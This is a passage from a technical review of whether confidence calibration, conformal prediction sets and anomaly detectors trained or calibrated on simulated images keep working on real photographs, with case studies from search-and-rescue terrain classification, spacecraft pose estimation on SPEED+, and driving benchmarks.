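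*AUGCAL* improved calibration modestly. It reduced ECE by 36% for entropy minimisation, 14% for self-training and 11% for the larger of two VisDA classifiers. Average confidence in wrong answers fell by only two to five percentage points, and stayed between 73% and 89%. Even these figures may overstate the effect, because the paper also reports a measure called overconfidence that should give the same values. It is defined as the expected confidence in mispredictions, and for entropy minimisation it was 0.83 both with and without *AUGCAL*.

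A heavier penalty further lowers confidence in mistakes but also reduces accuracy. With ten times the usual weight, the entropy-minimisation model's error on wrong answers fell to 0.676, and its mIoU dropped to 64.3, below where it had started. With a hundred times the usual weight, the error was 0.522 and the mIoU was 27.7.

### A low error on one per cent of the image

These models had to classify every pixel or image. A model that can leave part of an image unlabelled may get a low ECE in another way. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a test of two perception models for search-and-rescue robots. The test sets contain 52 renders of a mock disaster site, made in the photorealistic robot simulator Isaac Sim, and 72 photographs of the physical site.

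One of the models is a brain-inspired classifier that sorts patches of 64 by 64 pixels into ground, grass, gravel and wood. It classified 60.4% of the simulated patches and 58.1% of the real ones correctly, and its ECE rose from 0.385 to 0.403. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy throughout, so the ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Average confidence must therefore have been about 99% on the simulated patches and 98% on the real ones. A test in simulation alone would have revealed this overconfidence.

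To check whether the rise of 0.018 could be due to chance, the researchers randomly resampled the test data 10,000 times and recalculated the change each time. Resampling individual patches gave a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.032, which excludes zero. But patches from the same image tend to share lighting and terrain, so they are not independent. Resampling whole images gave an interval of −0.022 to 0.059, which includes zero, so it is unclear whether calibration got worse at all. The change also differed by terrain, with calibration error rising from 0.253 to 0.324 for ground and falling slightly for wood.

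The other model, a segmenter from the widely used YOLO family, scored much better on the photographs than on the renders, but it labelled few pixels in either. Its ECE fell from 0.448 on the renders to 0.035 on the photographs, and its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 98.5%. Both measures ignore unlabelled pixels. The segmenter labelled 6% of the pixels in the renders and only 1% in the photographs, even though its confidence threshold was just 0.001. Argüello Ron and colleagues use the term emission coverage for the share of the input on which a model gives any answer. A robot using the labels from the photographs would have had reliable information about a small part of the scene and none about the rest.

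The 0.035 rests on even less evidence. The researchers scored a labelled pixel only if its true class was grass, gravel or wood, which left 217,528 pixels, or about 0.3% of those in the photographs. Mismatched class names may also explain part of the low accuracy on the renders. The segmenter's most common output was a search-and-rescue class with no terrain equivalent, which the researchers never counted as correct. The segmenter assigned this class to 87% of the labelled pixels in the renders but 58% in the photographs. It was trained on a separate nine-class dataset that the paper does not describe as simulated, so the results compare two test sets and may not show what happens to confidence learned in simulation.

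### Corrections fitted in simulation

Argüello Ron and colleagues next recalibrated both models on simulated validation images and applied the corrections unchanged to the photographs. Besides temperature scaling, they tried Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from score to probability for each class, and isotonic regression, which can fit a curve of any shape that never falls. The table gives the resulting ECE.

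| Correction | Classifier, renders | Classifier, photographs | Segmenter, renders | Segmenter, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 0.403 | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.201 | 0.642 |
| Platt scaling | 0.046 | 0.073 | 0.301 | 0.245 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.044 | 0.071 | 0.301 | 0.248 |

Isotonic regression cut the classifier's ECE on photographs by 82%, and the other two corrections did about as well. For the segmenter, all three raised the ECE on photographs, and temperature scaling raised it 18-fold.

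A correction fitted in simulation works on real images only if the model makes much the same error on both. The classifier did, with confidence about 40 percentage points too high in each case. The segmenter was badly overconfident on synthetic images, so the fitted temperature was 19, which flattened its scores. On real images its few labels were nearly always right, but the flattened scores gave them an average confidence of only about 34%.

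A correction fitted on synthetic images can also worsen calibration on real ones by raising confidence. Chattopadhyay and colleagues fitted a temperature on held-out synthetic images from VisDA, for a classifier already trained with *AUGCAL*. On real images, the classifier's average confidence in wrong answers rose from 88% to 93% and its ECE from 0.072 to 0.080. Dividing the logits by the temperature raises the top confidence only if the temperature is below 1, so the classifier had probably been underconfident on the synthetic images.

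Some corrections change the predicted labels as well as the confidence. Platt scaling and isotonic regression adjust each class separately, so a different class can end up with the highest score. In the search-and-rescue test, isotonic regression raised the classifier's accuracy on photographs from 58.1% to 66.7%. But *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) warns that a correction fitted on a small held-out set can make a segmentation worse, and recommends methods that keep the original labels.

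### Prediction sets that list every terrain

The researchers also tried conformal prediction on the terrain classifier, again calibrating with simulated images. At coverage targets of 95%, 90% and 80%, split conformal prediction returned all five possible labels (the four terrains and a background class) for every patch, so coverage was 100% but the label sets were uninformative.

The classifier's extreme confidence caused this. Each score adds up the classifier's outputs from the most likely label down to the true one. If the classifier gives gravel 0.99999999, the sum is practically 1 whichever label is true. Of the 16,673 calibration scores, 87% were within a ten-millionth of 1, so the threshold was 1 and every label passed. The same happened on simulated test images, so the move to photographs did not cause it. For spacecraft, Chenni and colleagues expect the opposite problem, that thresholds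 set on synthetic images will be too small for real ones.

Weighting the simulated images to resemble the photographs changed nothing, because too few scores were below 1. The renders and photographs also overlapped very little, and a simple classifier given only the average and spread of each image's colours could tell them apart almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). Softening the label classifier's outputs with a temperature of 12 before scoring worked somewhat better. With a 90% target, coverage was then 86% on renders and 93% on photographs, and the prediction sets contained four labels on average.

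Adaptive conformal inference came closest to the targets, with coverage on photographs within one percentage point of each. It enlarges later sets after a miss and shrinks them after a hit. The sets averaged 4.2 labels at the 95% target, 3.5 at 90% and 2.5 at 80%. Argüello Ron and colleagues describe the method as informative at every target, but this is too generous at 95%, because none of the test patches was background and a fixed list of the four terrains would always have contained the correct label with fewer labels. The method also needs the true label after each prediction, which a robot crossing rubble seldom gets.

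All these results come from one arena, and the researchers did not test ensembles or dropout. With 72 real test images, the study can't show how common these failures are, but it is good evidence that they can occur.

### Detectors and the objects they miss

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence, so an object it misses gets no confidence. The usual measure of calibration, detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), compares confidence with precision, the share of boxes that match an actual object, as *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) explains. Suppose a set of simulated images contains 100 cars, and a detector draws 90 boxes at a confidence of 0.9, of which 81 are correct. On real images with 100 cars, it draws 40 boxes at 0.9, of which 36 are correct. The D-ECE is zero both times, although the detector missed 19 cars in simulation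 and 64 in reality.

Tests with Sim10k, a set of 10,000 synthetic images with labelled cars, show a similar pattern. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) reports results for two detectors trained on Sim10k and tested on Cityscapes. FCOS's average precision fell from 87.5 out of 100 on synthetic images to 45.2 on real ones, but its D-ECE improved from 0.129 to 0.095. Deformable DETR's average precision fell from 89.9 to 49.7, while its D-ECE hardly changed, from 0.075 to 0.073. An FCOS detector trained on Cityscapes itself had a D-ECE of 0.094, so by this measure training on synthetic images did almost no harm to calibration.

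Other Sim10k tests were less favourable. *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021) found that a detector trained on Sim10k was poorly calibrated on Cityscapes, while one trained on Cityscapes was much better calibrated. Calibration also varies with the adaptation method. In *TeST* (2022), three ways of adapting a Sim10k-trained detector to Cityscapes led to D-ECEs of 0.089, 0.132 and 0.156. The 2023 paper also proposes a training penalty that lowered the FCOS detector's D-ECE on Cityscapes from 0.095 to 0.066, but also lowered its average precision by about one point.

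Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) question how researchers obtained such figures. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, they argue that the usual metrics, and the usual way of applying temperature scaling for comparison, have led to incorrect conclusions. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), they showed that common protocols measure calibration on one set of boxes and accuracy on another. A deployed detector discards boxes that score below a threshold, so they measure both on the boxes that remain. In their tests on street images with simulated fog, isotonic regression improved the boxes' calibration, but the detector still located objects less well than in clear air, which supports measuring the two together. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also describes an earlier detector whose errors on unfamiliar street images were mostly missed objects, and notes that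 thresholds chosen on familiar data don't guarantee any particular miss rate on new data.

A detector can also look well calibrated when only its top-class probabilities are. Suppose it gives a box 0.6 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "e-scooter rider". A planner may need both numbers, because pedestrians and riders move at different speeds. Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024) found in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* that detectors often appear well calibrated for the most likely class while their probabilities for the other classes are poorly calibrated. They did not test transfer from synthetic to real images, but an ECE based only on the top class would miss the same fault there.

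*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of how detectors transfer between settings, cautions that aligning a detector's features for simulated and real images doesn't guarantee calibration either. It adds that calibration error can vary with an object's class, size and position in the image. Poor calibration can also harm adaptation, because many methods train the detector on its own most confident boxes and so reinforce its confident mistakes.

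### Rare classes in driving scenes

In segmentation, averaging calibration error over all pixels can hide errors on small classes, much as ignoring missed objects does. Road, buildings and sky fill most of a street image. In the Grand Theft Auto images, pedestrians occupy only 0.36% of the pixels, according to *Better than Average* (2026). If their share were the same in the test images, a model's errors on pedestrians would add at most 0.0036 to its ECE over all pixels, even if it were wrong about every pedestrian pixel with full confidence.

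Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DA-Cal*, instead calculate the error for each class and then average over the classes, so pedestrians count as much as road. On the transfer from the game to Cityscapes, one of the adapted models they tested had an ECE of 0.104 and an mIoU of 75.5. That model used masked image consistency, which trains a model to label hidden parts of an image from their surroundings. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' self-training model used the same technique and reached almost the same mIoU, 75.6, but they calculated its ECE over the pixels of each image and got 0.029. The two models are nearly the same, yet the first ECE is more than three times the second. The averaging may not explain the whole difference, because the models were trained separately.

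Class-averaged ECE is clearly higher after training on synthetic images than after training on real ones. With one network design, the ECE on Cityscapes was 0.210 for a model trained only on the game, 0.126 after adaptation with unlabelled photographs, and 0.063 for a model trained on real labels. With SYNTHIA, a smaller synthetic dataset, it was 0.271 before adaptation and 0.187 after. In an earlier comparison of seven transfers, *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022) also lists SYNTHIA to Cityscapes among those with the worst ECEs and attributes this to differences between the sets of labels.

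In these tests, a temperature fitted on synthetic images lowered the adapted model's ECE on the game-to-Cityscapes transfer from 0.126 to 0.103, whereas on VisDA such a temperature had made calibration worse. Li and colleagues lowered the Cityscapes ECE further, to 0.058, with a small network that sets a separate temperature for each pixel. They trained this network without real labels, by checking whether the segmenter learned well from the softened predictions. The network set higher temperatures, which reduce confidence, at the edges of objects and on surfaces such as road and foliage, where the game's textures differ from real ones.

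Training on real images does not guarantee calibration on other real images. *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift* (2021) found that models were almost perfectly calibrated on the kind of images they had learned from, but the ECE of a model trained on Cityscapes rose from 0.015 to 0.096 when it was tested on BDD, another collection of real driving images. In tests by Li and colleagues, calibration was worse after a move from clear to bad weather than after a move from a game to photographs. A model trained on clear-weather Cityscapes images had an ECE of 0.327 without adaptation on real images of fog, night, rain and snow, while the model of the same design trained on the game had an ECE of 0.210 in clear weather. Part of the bad-weather error comes from the harder images, since even a model trained on labelled bad-weather images had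 an ECE of 0.126. A developer who tests a simulator-trained model only on clear-weather photographs may therefore miss a larger error in bad weather.

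## Do prediction sets calibrated on synthetic data keep their coverage?

Conformal prediction loses its coverage guarantee when it is calibrated on rendered images and tested on real ones. In two spacecraft navigation studies from November 2026, Dolgov, in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, and Chenni and colleagues each calibrated prediction sets on synthetic images of a satellite and tested them on photographs of a mockup. At a target of 90%, coverage on the photographs was as high as 80% in one study and as low as 9% in the other.

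### A benchmark that changes little except appearance

Both studies used the benchmark from *SPEED+* (Park, Märtens and colleagues, 2021), which contains 59,960 rendered images of Tango, a small satellite, and 9,531 photographs of a half-scale mockup in a laboratory. One robot arm holds the mockup and another holds the camera, so the true position and orientation (the pose) are known precisely. In 6,740 of the photographs, called lightbox, diffuse panels imitate sunlight reflected from the Earth. In the other 2,791, called sunlamp, an arc lamp imitates direct sunlight and causes glare, hard shadows and overexposed pixels.

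SPEED+ keeps the geometry nearly fixed between its renders and its photographs, whereas most moves from simulation to reality change the scene and its appearance together. Park and colleagues took the photographs first, then made the renders using the real camera's measured parameters and distances drawn from 2.25 to 10 metres, a range that covers the distances in the photographs. Dolgov checked the match by fitting one constant pose to the synthetic labels and predicting it for every image. The average rotation error was 125° on the renders and 126° on both sets of photographs, so none of the three sets has noticeably easier orientations.

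The match is imperfect. The mockup has infrared markers and mounting holes that the renders lack. Park and colleagues also removed sunlamp photographs with reflections too strong for a person to judge the pose even roughly, so the benchmark omits the worst lighting. The European Space Agency (ESA) ran a competition on these images, and its *Pose Estimation 2021* (2021) describes the photographs as a "weaker surrogate" for images taken in space. On 25 photographs from Tango's actual mission, one network's errors had a similar distribution to its errors on the mockup. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

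### The same cone for every image

Dolgov trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, to output a pose directly, and calibrated it on 1,000 fresh synthetic images. For orientation, the conformal score is the angle between the estimate and the truth, so the prediction set is a cone containing every orientation within a fixed angle of the estimate. For position, the score is the error in metres and the set is a sphere.

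Dolgov compared four versions of the network. In the frozen versions, the network kept the features it had learned from everyday photographs, and only a small output module learned from the spacecraft images. In the adapted versions, the last stage of the network also learned from the spacecraft images. One frozen version and one adapted version trained on images with random changes to brightness, contrast, blur, noise and glare. The table shows the size of the cone and its coverage at a 90% target, as ranges over three training runs.

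| Version | Cone angle | Coverage, renders | Coverage, lightbox | Coverage, sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 124°–132° | 89–90% | 64–71% | 53–59% |
| Frozen, altered images | 136°–138° | 89–91% | 75–76% | 70–71% |
| Adapted | 26°–31° | 89–90% | 21–27% | 9–13% |
| Adapted, altered images | 28°–33° | 91% | 33–38% | 13–15% |

The adapted versions had an average rotation error of about 18° on renders, so a cone of about 30° contained the true orientation 90% of the time. On sunlamp photographs, the average error rose to between 84° and 88°, but the cone stayed the same size. To reach 90% coverage on these photographs, the version without altered images would need a cone of about 160°, which includes 78% of all possible orientations.

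The frozen versions had much higher coverage on the photographs, but their cones were too wide to navigate by. In the version without altered images, the cones contained 42% to 49% of all orientations. Random guessing would therefore give 42% to 49% coverage, and this version reached only 53% to 59% on sunlamp. Coverage alone would rank it above the adapted network, although its average error on sunlamp was larger, at 115° compared with 88°.

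Dolgov concludes that the model does not detect its own failures. This is partly due to the design, because the network outputs no confidence and every image gets a cone of the same size, however hard the image is. The cone is also never empty, so nothing in the output indicates a miss.

Dolgov also tried to adapt the network to the photographs without using labels. Normalisation layers rescale each internal feature using its average and spread over the training images. Dolgov recomputed these statistics for the network's last stage from half of the photographs in each set and tested on the other half. The rotation error fell for all six adapted networks, by an average of 5° on lightbox and 9° on sunlamp, but coverage rose only to 24–40% on lightbox and 11–20% on sunlamp.

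Coverage barely rose because it counts only the errors inside the cone. On sunlamp, the average error of the adapted version without altered images fell from about 90° to 80°, still far outside a cone of about 30°, and its coverage rose from about 10% to 12%. The procedure changed the network but left the cone at the size set by the synthetic errors.

The match in distances matters because position coverage depends on distance, even in simulation. There, the sphere contained the true position for 93% of the nearest fifth of targets but only 81% of the farthest fifth, so a test set with more distant targets would have had lower coverage even if it looked exactly like the renders. On sunlamp, coverage was 58% for the nearest fifth and 0.1% for the farthest, because the network's distance estimates hardly changed with the true distance and placed far targets much too close. Rotation coverage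 on sunlamp was between 7% and 12% at every distance, so the mix of distances cannot explain why it was so low.

This network's average errors are too large for navigation, and Dolgov describes it as a diagnostic baseline. Its results don't show whether coverage also collapses for an accurate estimator.

### Eleven landmarks and a set of poses

Chenni and colleagues used a much more accurate estimator, a network that locates 11 landmarks on the craft. They applied a conformal method from Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*:

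1. For each landmark in a calibration image, multiply the distance between its estimated and true locations by the network's confidence. The product is large when the network is confidently wrong.
2. Take the largest of the 11 products as the score of the image, and set the threshold from these scores in the usual way.
3. In a new image, divide the threshold by each landmark's confidence to get the radius of its disk.
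4. Keep every pose that would place all 11 landmarks inside their disks. These poses form the prediction set.

Suppose ten landmarks are off by 2 pixels and one is off by 12, all with a confidence of 0.1. The worst landmark sets the image's score, which is 12 × 0.1 = 1.2. At a threshold of 0.6, that one landmark puts the true pose outside the set. Using the worst landmark is strict, but it lets the guarantee carry over from landmarks to poses. If each disk had 90% coverage and the misses were independent, all 11 disks would contain their landmarks only 0.9¹¹ ≈ 31% of the time.

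The method works when calibration and test images come from the same source. Yang and Pavone calibrated it on 200 photographs of objects on a table and tested it on 1,214. Coverage was generally within five percentage points of the 90% and 60% targets. The test images included the 200 used for calibration, which makes the result look slightly better than it is.

Chenni and colleagues trained their network and set the threshold using only synthetic images, then tested on all the SPEED+ photographs. Coverage held at a 95% target, reaching 96.6% on lightbox and 96.8% on sunlamp, but did not hold at lower targets.

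| Target | Photographs | Set contains the truth | Set is empty | Set excludes the truth but is not empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Lightbox | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| 90% | Sunlamp | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| 80% | Lightbox | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% |
| 80% | Sunlamp | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| 70% | Lightbox | 10.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% |
| 70% | Sunlamp | 1.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |

### Flagged and silent failures

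If the prediction set is empty, the spacecraft can detect the failure and reject the estimate. A set can be empty because the craft is rigid, so a single pose has to put all 11 landmarks inside their disks. If the network places one antenna tip on the wrong corner of the craft, there may be no such pose.

A prediction set can exclude the true pose without being empty, in which case the failure goes unnoticed. Suppose all 11 estimates are off by 12 pixels in the same direction and the disks have a radius of 6 pixels. A pose slightly to one side then fits every disk, while the true pose fits none. Checking for empty sets therefore detects inconsistent errors but misses errors that all point the same way.

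On sunlamp, silent failures fell from 40.9% to 26.0% of images when the coverage target dropped from 80% to 70%, but only because more prediction sets were empty. Among non-empty sets, the share that excluded the truth was 22% at a 90% target, 79% at 80% and 95% at 70%.

A batch of images can show that the guarantee has failed, though a single image cannot. If the guarantee holds at a 90% target, at most about 10% of sets miss the true pose, including any that are empty. But the sets were empty for 11.6% of the lightbox images and 15.9% of the sunlamp images. At a 70% target, where the limit is 30%, they were empty for 46.1% and 72.4%. A spacecraft could count empty sets without any labels, although a low count would not prove that coverage had held. The count could also be too high, because Yang and Pavone search for poses by random sampling, which may find none when a set is small but not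 empty.

Many of the failures were also mild. At the 70% target on sunlamp, only 1.5% of the sets contained the truth, but the pose estimates had an average rotation error below 6°. The disks were so small that they missed the truth even when the estimate was fairly good. A controller that used the set as a hard limit on the pose would still go wrong, but by far less than with Dolgov's network, whose average error on the same photographs was above 80°.

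### Calibrating on translated images

Recalibrating on labelled photographs would restore the guarantee, but such photographs do not exist before a mission. Chenni and colleagues instead used two image-translation models, CycleGAN and DUNIT, to redraw the synthetic calibration images in the style of photographs. The models learn to do this from a collection of renders and a collection of photographs, without pose labels or matching pairs. If translation changes the textures and lighting but leaves the outline of the craft in place, the known pose of the render is still correct. Recalibrating on the translated images changes the threshold and leaves the pose network as it was.

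With CycleGAN at a 90% target, coverage rose from 80.4% to 93.6% on lightbox and from 66.0% to 92.9% on sunlamp. DUNIT gave nearly the same figures. Silent failures fell to at most 3.3% of images at all three targets in the table. At a 95% target, coverage was slightly too low, at 94.5% on lightbox and 93.7% on sunlamp with CycleGAN.

The drawback is that the sets are much larger. In one example photograph from each collection, the median disk radius at a 90% target grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The pose estimate also became less accurate, because it is an average over poses sampled from the disks. Its median position error rose from 2.6 to 11.8 centimetres on lightbox and from 4.2 to 11.8 centimetres on sunlamp.

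Synthetic calibration kept its coverage at the 95% target because its prediction sets were very large, as they were for the terrain classifier whose sets listed every label. For a fixed network and fixed photographs, coverage can rise only if the threshold does. Synthetic calibration at 95% gave higher coverage than translated calibration at 90%, so its threshold must have been higher and its disks larger. Raising the target from 90% to 95% must therefore have increased the radius under synthetic calibration in the example photographs from about 11 pixels to more than 86.

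Translation did not make the calibration images equivalent to the photographs. At a 70% target, coverage with CycleGAN was 92.1% on lightbox and 87.9% on sunlamp, far above what exchangeable images would give. The translated images must have been harder for the network than most of the photographs. Chenni and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the sunlamp translations overexpose parts of the craft, which hides some landmarks. Excess coverage is the safer error, but with another satellite or another kind of light, coverage could fall below the target.

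Chenni and colleagues recommend a moderate target as a compromise. With a 70% target, the disks in the example photographs had a median radius of 26 to 29 pixels, and the pose estimates were about as accurate as with synthetic calibration. But an engineer would need labelled photographs to learn that a 70% target gives about 90% coverage in practice.

The method also depends on unlabelled photographs that resemble those of the mission. Conditions in this test were unusually good because the translation models were trained on the same photographs later used as test images. Park and colleagues note in their SPEED+ paper that a servicing spacecraft typically has no images of its target before rendezvous. Photographs of a mockup could be used instead, but coverage could fall again under any lighting they don't include.

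Both studies used unlabelled photographs. Dolgov's normalisation changed the network but kept the threshold, so errors fell while coverage hardly moved. The other study used translation to adjust the threshold for an unchanged network, which restored coverage but left the pose estimates about the same or worse. A better threshold would not make Dolgov's prediction sets useful on sunlamp, because a cone wide enough to give the right coverage would include most orientations.

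### Why the two studies differ so much at 90%

At the same 90% target on the same sunlamp photographs, coverage was 66.0% in one study and 9% to 15% for the adapted networks in the other. Part of the difference comes from where the threshold lies among the errors. The loss of coverage is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the simulated and real scores, and the table shows this bound for each result. The bounds for Dolgov use the coverage measured on separate synthetic test images, while those for Chenni and colleagues assume that coverage on synthetic images equals the target.

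| Result | Minimum distance, lightbox | Minimum distance, sunlamp |
|---|---|---|
| Dolgov, frozen, 90% target | 0.14–0.25 | 0.18–0.35 |
| Dolgov, adapted, 90% target | 0.53–0.67 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Chenni and colleagues, 95% target | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chenni and colleagues, 90% target | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Chenni and colleagues, 80% target | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Chenni and colleagues, 70% target | 0.60 | 0.69 |

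The distance between two distributions is the same whatever the coverage target, so the largest lower bound from any of a network's results applies to all of them. For Chenni and colleagues' network, the distance is at least 0.60 on lightbox and 0.69 on sunlamp, close to the figures for Dolgov's adapted networks. The scores shifted heavily in both studies, but Chenni and colleagues' 90% threshold was high enough to hide much of the shift.

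Their threshold was that high because a minority of synthetic images had very large scores. The score depends on the worst of 11 landmarks, so a single gross error can make it very large. Yang and Pavone warn that such outliers can inflate the threshold. They also prove that a common remedy, a function that damps large errors on each landmark, leaves the sets unchanged because it keeps the scores in the same order. Most photographs scored higher than a typical render but lower than the worst renders, so a threshold set by the worst renders covered them, while one set by more typical renders did not.

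The estimators differ as well. Chenni and colleagues used a network that outputs a probability map for each landmark, while Dolgov's outputs landmark coordinates directly. In 2021, Park and colleagues trained a network of each kind, and a third that classifies the orientation, on SPEED+ renders and tested them on sunlamp. The average rotation error was 48° for the probability-map network, 81° for the coordinate network and 93° for the orientation classifier.

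The choice of score may matter too. Chenni and colleagues' disks widen when the network's confidence drops, while Dolgov's cone has a fixed size. How much the widening helped is unknown, because neither network was tested with the other study's score.

So a tester using one network and one set of photographs could report that coverage held at a 95% target, dropped at 90% or fell almost to zero at 70%. A test of transfer should report coverage and prediction set size at several targets.

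### A claim that calibration carries over from CARLA

An earlier study reached a more hopeful conclusion about driving. In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) calibrated an object classifier on 542 simulated images containing 3,000 objects, all from the CARLA simulator, and used it on real streets. For each object, they calculate a score meant to be a lower limit on the probability that the classifier's top label is right. If the score is below 0.7, the robot looks again, for example by turning its camera, before a language model writes a driving plan.

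Conformal prediction does not guarantee this lower limit, even in simulation. Its guarantee applies to an error rate chosen before the image is seen, but Bhatt and colleagues derive a new rate for each image from the classifier's second-highest confidence. If the classifier is confidently wrong, its second-highest confidence is tiny, so the supposed lower limit is close to 1.

Bhatt and colleagues justify using the CARLA calibration on real images by arguing that the simulated and real images are identically distributed. Their evidence is a quantile–quantile (Q–Q) plot, which compares the percentiles of two samples. The points lie near the diagonal, as they would if the distributions matched. But according to their appendix, the plot includes only the confidence scores of correct predictions, so it cannot show whether the classifier is wrong more often on real images or how confident it is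 when wrong.

Suppose the classifier is right about 95% of objects in CARLA and 70% of real ones, and its correct predictions have the same distribution of confidence in both, so the Q–Q plot is a perfect diagonal. Suppose also that every wrong prediction has a higher conformal score than every correct one, which is plausible because a wrong prediction gives the true label little confidence. A threshold set for 90% coverage in CARLA then admits 90 of every 95 correct predictions and none of the wrong ones. On real images, the same threshold gives coverage of 0.70 × 90/95 = 66%.

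The other results do not show whether coverage holds on real images. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% as the threshold for looking again went from 0.5 to 0.9, but Bhatt and colleagues measured this in the CARLA simulator. On 50 real scenes, they checked whether the driving plans obeyed ten logical rules, such as waiting for pedestrians. Four plans broke a rule, and all four had low scores on a separate measure of confidence in the plan. This suggests that the measure can identify bad plans, although four failures are few. The check does not test the classifier's calibration. Bhatt and colleagues needed the true labels of the real images to select the correct predictions for the Q–Q plot, so they could have used those labels to measure coverage directly.

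## Do detectors of unfamiliar inputs work after the move to real data?

A detector of unfamiliar inputs trained in simulation can work on real data, but its alarm threshold may not transfer. The detector may have learned how rendered images look, in which case it flags every real image. Scoring well on artificial anomalies is also weak evidence that it will score well on real ones, because it may detect the artificial ones through cues that real ones lack, such as pasted edges or mismatched lighting.

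### A threshold set in the simulator

Engineers often choose a detector's threshold from its scores on ordinary inputs. For several detectors tested in the CARLA simulator, *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on ordinary drives, so that 5% of ordinary frames raise a false alarm. This rate holds only for frames whose scores have the same distribution as those used to set the threshold.

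Suppose the pavement robot's detector gives ordinary simulated frames scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms. Scores for frames with artificial obstacles have the same spread but a mean of 3, so the detector misses 9% of those frames. On the real pavement, camera noise that the renderer never produced raises every score by 1.5. Real obstacles also lack the pasted edges that accounted for half of the difference in mean score between obstacle frames and ordinary frames. The table adds these changes one at a time.

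| Frames | Threshold | False alarms | Misses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1.645 | 5% | 9% | 0.98 |
| Real camera noise | 1.645 | 44% | 0.2% | 0.98 |
| Real camera noise, no pasted edges | 1.645 | 44% | 9% | 0.86 |
| Real camera noise, no pasted edges, new threshold | 3.145 | 5% | 56% | 0.86 |

Camera noise alone leaves the AUROC unchanged because it shifts both groups' scores by the same amount. A tester who reported only the AUROC would not notice that nearly half of all ordinary frames now raise an alarm. With the old threshold, the robot misses 9% of real obstacles, the same as in the simulator, because the noise makes up for the missing edges. Resetting the threshold requires only ordinary real frames and brings false alarms back to 5%, but the robot then misses more than half of the obstacles, which the engineers could discover only by testing with real obstacles.

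Scores can also fall. If slight blur in the real camera's images lowered every score by 1, only 0.4% of ordinary frames would raise an alarm. That would look like an improvement, but the detector would miss 36% of obstacles, even if they kept their pasted edges.

New surroundings can be enough to cause false alarms. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a detector that uses image features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. When the researchers calibrated it without ordinary frames from the test routes, its false-alarm rate rose sharply, which they attribute to the visual novelty of those routes. Both sets of routes were in the driving simulator CARLA, and moving from CARLA to real streets changes the surroundings far more than switching routes within it.

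Simulation can also make a detector look worse than it is. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, a language model judged scenes using descriptions from an object detector trained on photographs. The object detector made mistakes on CARLA's renderings. The researchers substituted the simulator's correct descriptions and showed that those mistakes had caused most of the language model's errors.

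### Rendered, pasted and real anomalies

In most public driving benchmarks, a detector gives every pixel of a street image an anomaly score. The anomalies are usually objects outside the 19 Cityscapes classes, such as animals or lost cargo. The benchmarks differ in how the anomalies got into the images.

| Benchmark | Source of the anomalies | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards | 3D models placed in CARLA scenes | 1,500 |
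| Fishyscapes Static | Objects from other photographs, blended into Cityscapes images | 1,000 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Real objects on German streets | 275 |
| RoadAnomaly | Real scenes, from web photographs | 60 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Real scenes, from web photographs | 100 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | Real objects on the road ahead | 327 |

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) introduced two datasets to get both variety and realism. StreetHazards is rendered and has more varied anomalies, while BDD-Anomaly consists of real photographs. According to *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), StreetHazards contains 250 different anomalous objects, while BDD-Anomaly has only motorcycles, bicycles and trains. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, criticise the real datasets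 of the time for this lack of variety and the synthetic ones for not representing real situations. Their own benchmark has only real images, with 26 kinds of anomaly and 31 kinds of obstacle, and they keep the test labels private so that nobody can tune a method to them.

Artificial anomalies are still worth keeping. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that researchers cannot record anomalies that would endanger traffic. *AnoVox* (2024), a benchmark of simulated scenes, adds that a large unlabelled collection of real drives will certainly contain some anomalies, so nobody can be sure which objects are new to a detector trained on it. A simulator lets the designer control what counts as normal.

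Some benchmark designs also make shortcuts harder. If a benchmark included pasted cars and pedestrians as well as pasted anomalies, a detector that reacted to pasting would wrongly flag the ordinary objects too. *SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) does something similar with CARLA videos of social anomalies, such as a child running away from a guardian. It pairs each kind of anomaly with an ordinary clip in the same scene, such as the child walking calmly beside the guardian. It also includes real clips of both normal and anomalous behaviour, so that a model cannot succeed by recognising CARLA's graphics.

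Detectors described as trained on real data may have been trained on simulated anomalies. *Systematic Review* (2024), which covers anomaly detection in connected and automated vehicles, counted 136 studies that trained on real data, 50 on simulated data and 15 on both. It classed a study's data as real if the driving data were real, even when the researchers had simulated the attacks.

### Do the rankings agree?

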